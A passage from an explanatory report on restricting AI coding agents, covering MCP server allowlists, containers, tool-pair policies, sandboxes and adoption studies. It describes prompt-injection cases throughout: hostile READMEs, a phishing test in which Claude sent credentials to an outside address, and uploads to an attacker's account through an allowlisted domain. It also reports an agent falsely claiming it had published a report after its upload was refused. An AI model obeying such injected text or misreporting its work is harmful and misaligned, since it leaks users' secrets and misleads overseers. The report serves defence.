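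Google doesn't publish a document of this kind, so Enclawed's connection to Gmail can skip the eight checks. Enclawed relies instead on its own signed extension, which specifies the Gmail server's approved address and the tools it allows. Gmail was the case that prompted the design, yet its protection doesn't include a signed statement from the server.

Metere, who wrote both the software and its tests, reports that all 48 tests passed using simulated servers and that a trial with Google's live Gmail server also worked. In a larger test, a language model generated 27,025 different forbidden tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the software refused every one. Those totals are weak evidence of how hard the system is to attack. Metere acknowledges that a cleverer model would have done no better, because the software accepts only exact tool names and the model had no signing key. The test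 inputs did expose a weakness in an earlier version, which didn't tie a document to particular hosts.

The document is evidence about a server only at the moment the host application checks it. Metere warns that an approved server can later add a parameter that collects personal data, or turn a read-only tool into one that makes changes. The signed version number doesn't prevent this, because none of the eight checks compares it with the running code. Metere leaves the problem to a separate monitor that would record each tool's description at first use and compare it with later ones. The design also doesn't yet have an online way to revoke a stolen signing key.

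### Limiting what a changed server can reach

Bühler and colleagues take a different approach with AgentBound. They run each local server in a container, so that a malicious update can reach only what the user has granted. AgentBound works in four steps:

1. The server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network.
2. When the agent starts the server, the user turns these into concrete permissions. Reading files becomes reading one folder, for example, and network access becomes access to one site.
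3. AgentBound starts the server in a Docker container that includes only the approved folders and environment variables.
4. A firewall blocks every network address that the user hasn't approved.

If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run.

The protection depends mostly on the second step, in which the user approves specific folders, variables and sites. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers. About 83% of the manifests included outgoing network access, 80% included reading environment variables, where keys are often kept, and 74% included reading files. A server with all three capabilities and no such limits could steal almost anything on the machine.

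#### How accurate are the manifests?

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 clear answers from developers. Bühler and colleagues sent the manifests of 96 servers to the developers, but 74% never replied. Of those who gave a clear answer, 17 accepted the manifest and 4 rejected it.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions about individual capabilities (96.4%), but many of those decisions were easy, since few servers need a camera or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a capability that the researcher had included, which could keep part of the server from working. In the other six, it granted a capability that the researcher had left out.

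#### Which attacks did the container stop?

Bühler and colleagues tried AgentBound on a malicious server of their own, four from a public dataset and ten from a security challenge. They count nine attacks that it can prevent. These examples show where the limit lies:

| Attack | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server tries to steal a private SSH key | Yes | The key is outside the approved folders |
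| A maps server switches to an attacker's address | Yes | The firewall allows only Google's address |
| A weather tool's new description asks for API keys | Yes | The configuration file is out of reach |
| A clock server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments | No | The payment uses a permitted connection |
| An attacker exploits a database flaw in a chat server | No | The server needs the database for its work |

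AgentBound probably wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp` either, because the server had to contact an email service to send mail, and the hidden recipient was part of an ordinary message.

The results also depend on carefully chosen permissions. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for these tests, and a tester approved the concrete permissions. A developer in a hurry might approve the whole home folder. Bühler and colleagues want server developers to ship the manifest with the server, so a malicious update could include a broader one. The user would then have to notice the new request. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it closes the network, so a malicious setup script might be able to send data out.

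The container is unlikely to slow servers enough to deter anyone from using it. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux. Servers took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer to start, not counting the time to install packages.

### What does a registry check?

A registry listing doesn't mean that an expert has examined the server, though users may assume it does. Anthropic's directory review isn't a security audit, and npm hosted `postmark-mcp` despite its copied name.

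A company with a private registry can read a server's code, pin a version and test the server before listing it. But if the harness compares only names or IDs, as GitHub's registry method does, the developer may run a different version from the one the company checked.

Thorough checks also take time. The two researchers who wrote manifests by hand each spent eight hours on 24 servers, or 20 minutes per server. At that rate, one pass through the roughly 6,000 servers listed in the PulseMCP catalogue in September 2025 would take 2,000 hours. The resulting manifests would list only what each server needs to access, and somebody would have to update them as the servers changed.

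Even a perfect identity check can't show that the approved code is safe. Bühler and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues in which a standard scanner found security vulnerabilities in about 7% of 1,899 servers, most often exposed credentials. If a company approves one of those servers and pins it by hash, the hash will keep matching because the approved code already contained the flaw.

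## Which risks remain when tiers and allowlists work as designed?

An agent at the web shop's company can still do harm even if the allowlist admits only servers that someone has reviewed and pinned to a version, the harness and the servers enforce the tier, and nobody has widened the tier. An approved server can return hostile text, and permitted tools can be dangerous in combination. An agent with a shell, credentials and a network connection can also reach a service whose MCP server the company has blocked.

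### Reviewed servers, unreviewed text

Pins and signatures help establish whose code is running, but they don't affect the text it fetches. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) gives the example of a GitHub connector that can pass every malware check and still load a README with hostile instructions into the model's context.

One defence is to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, which a small, fast model can do. Anthropic accepts the added delay because checking afterwards doesn't work. If hostile text has already led the agent to leak data, the leak appears in the log only as a successful, authorized call.

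Models have also become more resistant to attacks. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5–6% when attackers had 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure matters more for a public issue tracker, where an attacker can file issues repeatedly.

Hostile text can also come from the user. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine task instructions. One step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The user had entered the instruction, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have stopped the transfer.

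### A rule for pairs of tools

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not what data it may pass to that tool. An agent whose tier includes a file reader and a comment tool can therefore publish a file's contents in a comment.

Many known flaws involve combinations of tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites automated tests of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

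Acharya and Gupta propose a composition policy, ρ, that gives each ordered pair of tools one of three values:

ρ : T × T → {allow, deny, audit}

T is the set of tools, and ρ(a, b) determines whether the agent may call b after a in the same run. The order matters because an agent can leak a private file in a comment only if it reads the file before posting. Acharya and Gupta haven't built or tested the system.

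Suppose the web shop has a tier for bug reports with three tools: `fetch_issue`, `read_file` and `post_comment`. A customer reports the one-cent error. The agent fetches the report, reads the pricing code and posts a comment explaining the cause. If the report instead contains an instruction to publish the shop's database password, a hijacked agent makes the same three calls in the same order. The company could set these rules:

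| Earlier tool | Later tool | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_issue` | `read_file` | allow | The agent has to look for the bug |
| `fetch_issue` | `post_comment` | allow | The agent may need to ask the customer for details |
| `read_file` | `post_comment` | deny | Private text could become public |

The last rule stops the theft at the third call. It also blocks the honest explanation and any other comment after the agent has read a file, even in a session with no text from strangers. Changing `deny` to `audit` would let both the explanation and the password through.

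Some conflicts arise only among three or more tools, so rules about pairs miss them. Schneider and colleagues give the example of three tools, one of which may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and the last in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone permits all three. Pair rules are also laborious to write, because a tier with 12 tools has 144 ordered pairs, counting each tool with itself.

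### Checking the whole set

Bernstein, software that starts and coordinates coding agents, checks an agent's tools as a set. Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* describes three tags, one for each element of Willison's lethal trifecta. Bernstein combines the tags of all the tools and refuses to start the agent if

tags(t₁) ∪ … ∪ tags(tₙ) = {private data, untrusted input, outward communication}

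Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model* lists the default tags. For the three tools in the example, they are:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted input | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `github.fetch_issue` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `fs.read` | Yes | No | No |
| `github.post_comment` | No | No | Yes |

Bernstein would block this agent before it could read the report. It would block the agent even without the comment tool, because it counts fetching an issue as outward communication. Under the default settings, an agent can't read a bug report and look for the fault in the code, even if it reports only to the developer. This restriction makes sense for a tool that opens any web address, since the address can carry data out, but it is harder to justify for a tool that sends GitHub an issue number.

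The company could change the tags, or split the job between an agent that reads the report and another that reads the code. But Anthropic warns that a system may trust a helper agent's summary more than the original text, which creates another route for prompt injection.

Other default tags are too lenient. Bernstein counts a README from a downloaded dependency as untrusted input, yet its file-reading tool has only the private-data tag. An agent that can read files and push code therefore passes the check, even though a hostile README would supply the missing element, untrusted input. File writing has no tags because the check is designed to catch data theft, not damage to code.

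Bernstein's check has two other acknowledged limits. It ignores arguments, so a comment on a private issue counts the same as one on a public issue. It also misses network traffic outside the declared tools. Unknown tools get all three tags, as do the entries for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Taken literally, the default rule would therefore prevent each of those agents from starting until the operator narrowed its access.

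### Labels for data

The design from Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, gives each tool a level from public to restricted, according to the most sensitive data it handles. In "clearance" mode, the default, all of a session's tools must have the same level. "Taint" mode lets levels mix but doesn't allow a tool above the public level in the same session as one that sends data out. Schneider and colleagues applied both modes to 16 policies covering 32 tools:

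| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Groups of three blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Taint | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These figures count possible combinations, not real tasks, and they depend on how the levels are spread across the catalogue. The catalogue labels file reading confidential, the shell restricted and web access public. Clearance mode therefore blocks a coding agent that can both read files and run tests. Taint mode permits that agent, but neither mode permits one that reads the code and looks up documentation online.

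A second check tracks the data the agent reads. In one example, an agent that has read only public documents is allowed to post a summary to Slack. In another, an agent queries employee salaries, and the system blocks its next upload and ends the session. Tracking data this way fits the work better than fixed labels do. But according to the paper's tables, the first check would have stopped even the harmless agent, because its file reader is labeled confidential and Slack sends data out.

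### The shell as another route

An agent blocked from using GitHub's MCP server can still reach GitHub through `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, as Apostolopoulos and Nikolaidis (2026) point out in *Beyond MCP*, an article for the security vendor Endor Labs. If the developer is logged in to `gh`, an agent with a shell can open pull requests through the developer's account without going through an MCP gateway.

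A list of approved commands offers limited protection. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of test attacks on agents by the company's red team. It warns that attackers can use `pytest` and `npm install` to run arbitrary code, but even a second model that reviews commands tends to approve them because they are part of normal development.

The harness can inspect a command before it starts but loses control once the command launches another program. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process in the sandbox.

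According to the University of Vermont, Claude Code's permission rules check every tool before it runs, while its sandbox confines shell commands and the programs they start. The sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file reader, so if a company protects a folder of keys only through the sandbox, the file reader can still read them. Users can't override an administrator's deny rule, but they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read.

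### Controls underneath the tools

NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more:

| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good places | Mandatory | Prevent data theft and remote control |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Keep the agent from planting code that runs later |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Protect hooks, skills (instruction packages for the agent) and local MCP definitions |
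| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hide keys and other projects |
| Sandbox the whole development environment | Recommended | Include hooks and MCP start scripts |
| Use a virtual machine with its own kernel | Recommended | Limit the damage from a kernel flaw |
| Ask the user about every exception, every time | Recommended | Keep an attacker from reusing an old approval |
| Supply only the secrets that the task needs | Recommended | Limit what a hijacked agent can steal |
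| Recreate the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Clear out old keys and code |

Asking about every exception risks approval fatigue, though NVIDIA expects exceptions to be rare.

#### Configuration files

NVIDIA would not let an agent edit its own configuration, even with the user's approval. The user would have to make the change by hand. This would block the kind of attack found in Windsurf, where prompt injection registered a new MCP server.

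#### Outgoing traffic

A company that allows a domain may be allowing everything the domain offers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, needs Anthropic's API, so its network allowlist included it. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files out because the destination was on the allowlist.

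Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" covering every function available at that address. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an upload using an attacker's key fails. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports a similar weakness in another sandbox, where attacks abusing trusted tools such as GitHub and npm could send keys out through approved channels.

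The filter has to read a request to tell whether it is a download or a leak. *AgentBouncer* (2026) explains that at the level of system calls, both appear as a connection, usually encrypted, to some address on port 443. Its proxy therefore examines the method, URL and body of each request.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training with reinforcement learning, describes network rules for the host, path and method. It says a policy has to fit the task as well as the host, because package registries can contain the fix the agent is supposed to write. A standing tier may therefore need some network rules that change with the task.

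#### Credentials

An agent can't leak credentials that are kept outside its environment. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a benchmark system in which a relay adds the model provider's key after a request has left the agent's environment. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host computer and gives its virtual machine a limited token for one session.

An agent that can read credentials can leak them even when its network access is blocked. When NVIDIA's testers couldn't send data out directly, they often persuaded agents to reveal credentials in the chat. NVIDIA recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, revoked as soon as the task is complete. These tokens also restrict access per task, and they work within a standing tier. A hijacked agent can still misuse a token until it expires, but only for what the token permits.

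#### Sandboxes

A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. According to Anthropic, an agent with unrestricted network access could leak the keys it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first connection to a new domain needs the user's approval or, in auto mode, a review by the classifier.

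The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so it also helps with approval fatigue. Anthropic advises developers to use permission-bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines.

Local MCP servers may run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved them out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some relied on programs on the user's computer, such as a database. It treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to enable. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing them. If a company follows Anthropic's approach, the allowlist may be the only barrier between an approved server's code and the user's files, so it becomes much more important to review servers before approving them.

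Isolation also makes agents less able to complete legitimate tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without strict limits on the network, files and privileges. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points under the limits. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

### Should isolation come first?

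Anthropic advises developers to contain the agent's environment first and steer the model's behaviour second. NVIDIA similarly argues that operating system limits should make rules about commands redundant, though the rules can still serve as a backup if the sandbox is misconfigured. The phishing exercise supports this view, because a network block would have stopped the theft whatever the model or the user believed.

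A sandbox can't distinguish harmful calls from safe ones when they go to a remote service that the agent is allowed to use. The connection to an issue tracker looks the same whether the agent is reading an issue or deleting it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes checking such calls at the boundary between the agent and its tools. Software at that boundary translates each call into an action and a resource, such as "update this issue", and applies a policy to both. This can separate reading from deleting, but it can't detect a hidden meaning in the free text of a comment.

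Singh and Srinivasa (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. They gave a coding agent small repository jobs, some of which involved uploading a report to an approved service. The attacks used hostile text containing instructions to leak a secret or change a protected file. The rules checked where a request went but not what it contained. The sandbox had no network access, so in the combined setups a program outside it forwarded the requests that the rules had approved.

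| Setup | Harmful attack runs, small set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed, small set | Harmless runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Rules only | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with forwarding | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
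| Both, plus a search for known secrets | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. Forwarding restored the uploads but also let some secrets out. The search for secrets checked for complete lines from the secrets file, so it missed one that the agent sent in a slightly different form. The experiment used one model and a few tasks written by the researchers, with each task run twice per setup, so the exact rates are unreliable. But the trade-off would probably appear in other setups, because a network block stops legitimate and harmful uploads alike.

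In a follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only a fixed public status message. The first version blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written the line breaks differently. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed it had published the report. A second version accepted the common ways of writing a line break, and it blocked both attacks and allowed both legitimate uploads.

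Isolation should come first for actions on the developer's machine, because tool rules can't control what a command does after it starts. For a remote service, the company has to write rules about the call, however good the sandbox is. Those rules work well when the content has a fixed form, like the status message. Bug explanations and pull request descriptions have no fixed form, so the company has to keep private data out of the session, have somebody read the text before it is sent, or accept the risk of a leak.

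## Who uses these restrictions, and what do they cost?

It takes time to read every comment before an agent posts it, and to maintain a tier or an allowlist. Companies rarely publish their settings, so it is hard to find out how many use these restrictions. Most of the available counts come from public code repositories.

### What do public repositories declare?

In June 2026 Madatha searched 10,008 public GitHub repositories for permission settings. The repositories came from four bands of popularity, from at most 10 stars to more than 1,000. Each had changed since the start of 2024 and contained at least one instruction or settings file for Claude Code, Cursor or Copilot, or workflow file for GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated builds. A program skipped any of these files under 100 bytes and searched the rest for text that declares a tool allowlist or, in a workflow, a block of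 permissions.

| Type of file | Files | Files that declare permissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent configuration | 6,145 | 31 | 0.5% |
| GitHub Actions workflow | 24,436 | 8,158 | 33.4% |

Madatha calls this result indicative and warns that the program is fragile. Workflows have a standard permissions block, but each agent product uses a different format, so the program could more easily miss permissions in agent files. It found 37 matches in those files, and a manual check rejected six, leaving 31. (The paper gives the number of matches as 19 in one place, but only 37 is consistent with the final count of 31.) Madatha reports no check of how many declarations the program missed, and with so few matches, even a handful of misses would change the share.

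Counting files also makes declarations look rarer than they are. The search included every file in a project's `.claude` folder, which may hold dozens of prompts but only one settings file. The 6,145 agent files came from 846 repositories, and the 31 declarations could come from as many as 3.7% of those repositories. The search also left out Codex's settings file, `config.toml`.

### Settings that never reach GitHub

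Anthropic advises teams to enforce their standards through managed settings. A search of public code won't find these settings, so you can't reliably tell from GitHub whether a company has a strict allowlist or none.

Individual developers' choices are hard to find too. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that some developers keep their agent settings in a separate repository for personal configuration. The permission mode may not be in any file, because a developer can set it with a command-line flag. This flag overrides the settings file, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

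The vendor's usage records, such as Anthropic's count of sessions that start in bypass mode, are better evidence of which modes people use. Less evidence is available for companies. For instance, Anthropic lets an organization turn auto mode off, but a public repository wouldn't show how many have done so.

### Newer counts

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,171 public repositories that they had scanned in September. They classed 2,660 of them as "setups", which combine at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills, hooks or MCP server definitions.

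| Finding | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Settings that approve a broad class of commands in advance | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skills that approve broad tool use in advance | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |

The last two rows count permissions that widen what the agent can do without asking. In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field in a skill file only waives the prompts for the tools it names. Other tools stay available, so the field is not an allowlist, despite its name. A count of "declared permissions" can therefore mix restrictions with exemptions from them.

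At least one broad approval of either kind appeared in 165 setups (6.2%). That is more than the 3.7% maximum implied by Madatha's data for declarations of any kind. Kapner and colleagues searched for repositories that advertise agent tools and dropped those with only instruction files, which explains some of the difference, but Madatha's program probably also missed some declarations.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of Claude Code's local settings files from GitHub, each listing permissions that a user had granted. The title of the resulting report, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access*, goes too far. People who published a file intended for their own machine may not be typical developers, and the files don't show whether a sandbox or an administrator's deny rule limited the agent anyway.

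*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,200 MCP server entries from projects' configuration files and matched 5,975 to known server projects. The entries show which servers a project has set up, but not whether an agent used them or whether a company's allowlist would have permitted them. None of these studies counts server allowlists. The closest figure for a restriction on a server is that roughly 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on read-only mode.

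### Restrictions that exist only as prose

Developers often write limits for their agents as instructions to the model. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files in August. A search for words such as "must" and "never" found 4,661 passages, and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Only about 4–16% of those rules had a corresponding built-in control in Claude Code, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule.

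A deny rule can enforce a ban on running `npm publish` by blocking the command. To enforce a ban on committing secrets, somebody has to add a scanner or write a hook, because the built-in controls can check commands and file paths but can't search a commit for passwords.

The search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files that a security practitioner read in full, so the percentages apply only to the rules it caught. Yan also measured whether a control exists, not whether the developer had turned it on. Still, if permission settings can't express most of what developers want, carelessness alone doesn't explain why the settings are little used.

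### Does an agent do worse with fewer tools?

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested Claude Code and Codex CLI with three sets of tools:

- the agent's usual tools
- a shell and tools for reading and searching, but no editing tools
- a single MCP tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands in one continuing session.

The agents attempted 93 computation tasks, such as processing data, and 100 repairs to existing code from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. They tried every task three times with each set of tools. The table compares the single tool with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper:

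| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost | Cost difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% | Yes |
| Computation | Codex CLI | +2.5 points | −6.7% | No |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | No |
| Repairs | Codex CLI | +0.3 points | −19.9% | Yes |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant, which makes a large loss unlikely. The agents may still not have done equally well, because a real difference of a point or two would be hard to detect with about 100 tasks. The single tool cost less or was statistically tied in every comparison. For Claude Code's repairs it cost more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

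Codex saved money on repairs by combining several lookups in one script. It made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, and its longest outputs were much shorter. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, which helps explain why it produced 40% more output tokens on repairs. Much of its extra cost came from failed runs. On the 49 repairs it usually solved with all three sets of tools, the cost difference fell to 4.1%.

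Removing tools didn't save money by itself. On repairs, Codex cost 4.8% more with the shell and no editing tools than with its usual set. The restrictions were also less strictly enforced on Codex than on Claude Code. Codex had no switch for disabling its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues had to tell the model not to use it. The model mostly followed this instruction, and in one batch of logs, edits made with that tool fell from 344 with the usual set to 4 with the shell alone.

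### Fewer tools, the same authority

An agent with only `execute_code` can still read and edit files, delete a folder, install a package or send a file to a stranger, because the tool runs any code the model writes. Yang and colleagues also turned off the permission prompts and the sandbox for every set of tools.

This can even make the agent harder to restrict. If an agent only needs to investigate the one-cent bug, its tier can include a file reader and leave out the editor. But if the agent has `execute_code`, only a sandbox can let it read files without also letting it edit them.

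The experiment therefore measures how much a different interface hinders agents, not how much least privilege does. Davidovich and colleagues ran coding agents under strict limits and found that removing real access hinders them more.

### Refused calls

The clearest figure for wrongly refused calls comes from auto mode, whose classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls in Anthropic's test. That sounds negligible, but a coding task can involve dozens of calls. If each had an independent 0.4% chance of a wrong refusal, the chance of at least one in 50 calls would be

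1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

Real refusals probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer tasks would run into one, but those tasks could run into several.

The closest evidence on standing restrictions is Noyan's test of broad department roles, in which 2% of tasks lost a permission they needed. A tier narrow enough to give real protection would presumably refuse more. These refusal rates don't include the time a developer spends noticing and dealing with a refusal, which could be seconds if the agent finds another permitted way or a day if an administrator has to change the tier. The few milliseconds a gateway adds are negligible by comparison. But a tier can also spare developers some of the prompts they almost always approve.

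### Administrators' work

None of these studies measured how many hours a company spends on its tiers and allowlists, but some of the work can be estimated. In AgentBound, writing manifests by hand took 20 minutes per server. At that rate, a company with 30 approved servers would spend ten hours on the first pass, and more whenever it accepts new versions. A quarter of MCP setups have an unpinned server, which avoids the work of updating version numbers but may bring in new code that nobody has reviewed.

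Administrators also have to know exactly how each product interprets its rules, which is easy to get wrong. Kapner and colleagues initially treated a broad approval of the `find` command as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. But Claude Code doesn't automatically approve `find` commands that do this. The program they had written to check their scanner contained the same mistake, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. A company that permits several coding agents has to keep track of such exceptions in each one.

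Automatic checks also create work. The scanner flagged 678 setups when it used all 31 candidate rules. After the researchers chose six rules, corrected the mistake about `find` and reviewed the doubtful cases, 475 remained. An administrator who ran the full scanner would have to do some of that sorting.

Agent configurations seldom change once written. Madatha found that 58% of agent files had only one commit. The files were young, with a median age of four months, but they also had fewer commits per month than workflows did, with a median of 0.4 compared with 0.6. This may mean that the files need little upkeep, or that nobody has gone back to check them.

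Madatha's main finding is that agent configurations spread by copying, based on exact duplicates in 10.1% of the tracked files after adjusting for forks. But 24,436 of the roughly 30,581 tracked files, about four-fifths, are workflows rather than agent configurations, so that percentage doesn't measure how common copying is among agent files.

### Restricting people instead of agents

A company can avoid some of this work by giving fewer people an agent. Goldman Sachs did so in guidance it updated in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*, a syndicated copy of a Bloomberg report from early November, the bank limited Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to engineers, with an exception for staff who combine trading, quantitative research and programming. A spokesperson said the bank considers factors such as productivity and risk management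 when deciding who should have a tool.

This limits who may use an agent, but engineers' agents have the same tools as before. The drawback is that traders lost access to tools that some of them had used to monitor clients' trading and model market changes.

Deutsche Bank, by contrast, gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds the developers responsible for the code they commit, PYMNTS reports. PYMNTS also surveyed chief financial officers at firms that use or are piloting AI agents. Of these, 43% would give an agent moderate access to systems with human approval, and none would give it full access. Developers who start Claude Code in bypass mode evidently disagree with these executives.

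### Official guidance

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Madatha describes as covering agents' identity, authorization, monitoring and interoperability. Identity and authorization matter for tiered access because a service can hold an agent to narrower limits than its user only if it can tell their credentials apart. NIST published its general AI risk management framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024, before coding agents with tools were widespread.

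OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists "excessive agency" and supply-chain weaknesses among the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Tiers are meant to reduce a risk close to excessive agency, and server approval addresses some supply-chain risks.

Madatha argues that the NIST documents provide terms for these risks but don't prescribe controls for the files that define an agent. Madatha isn't a neutral assessor, having designed Rel(AI)Build to fill that gap. Some government advice, such as Defra's guidance on GitHub's MCP server, is more specific.
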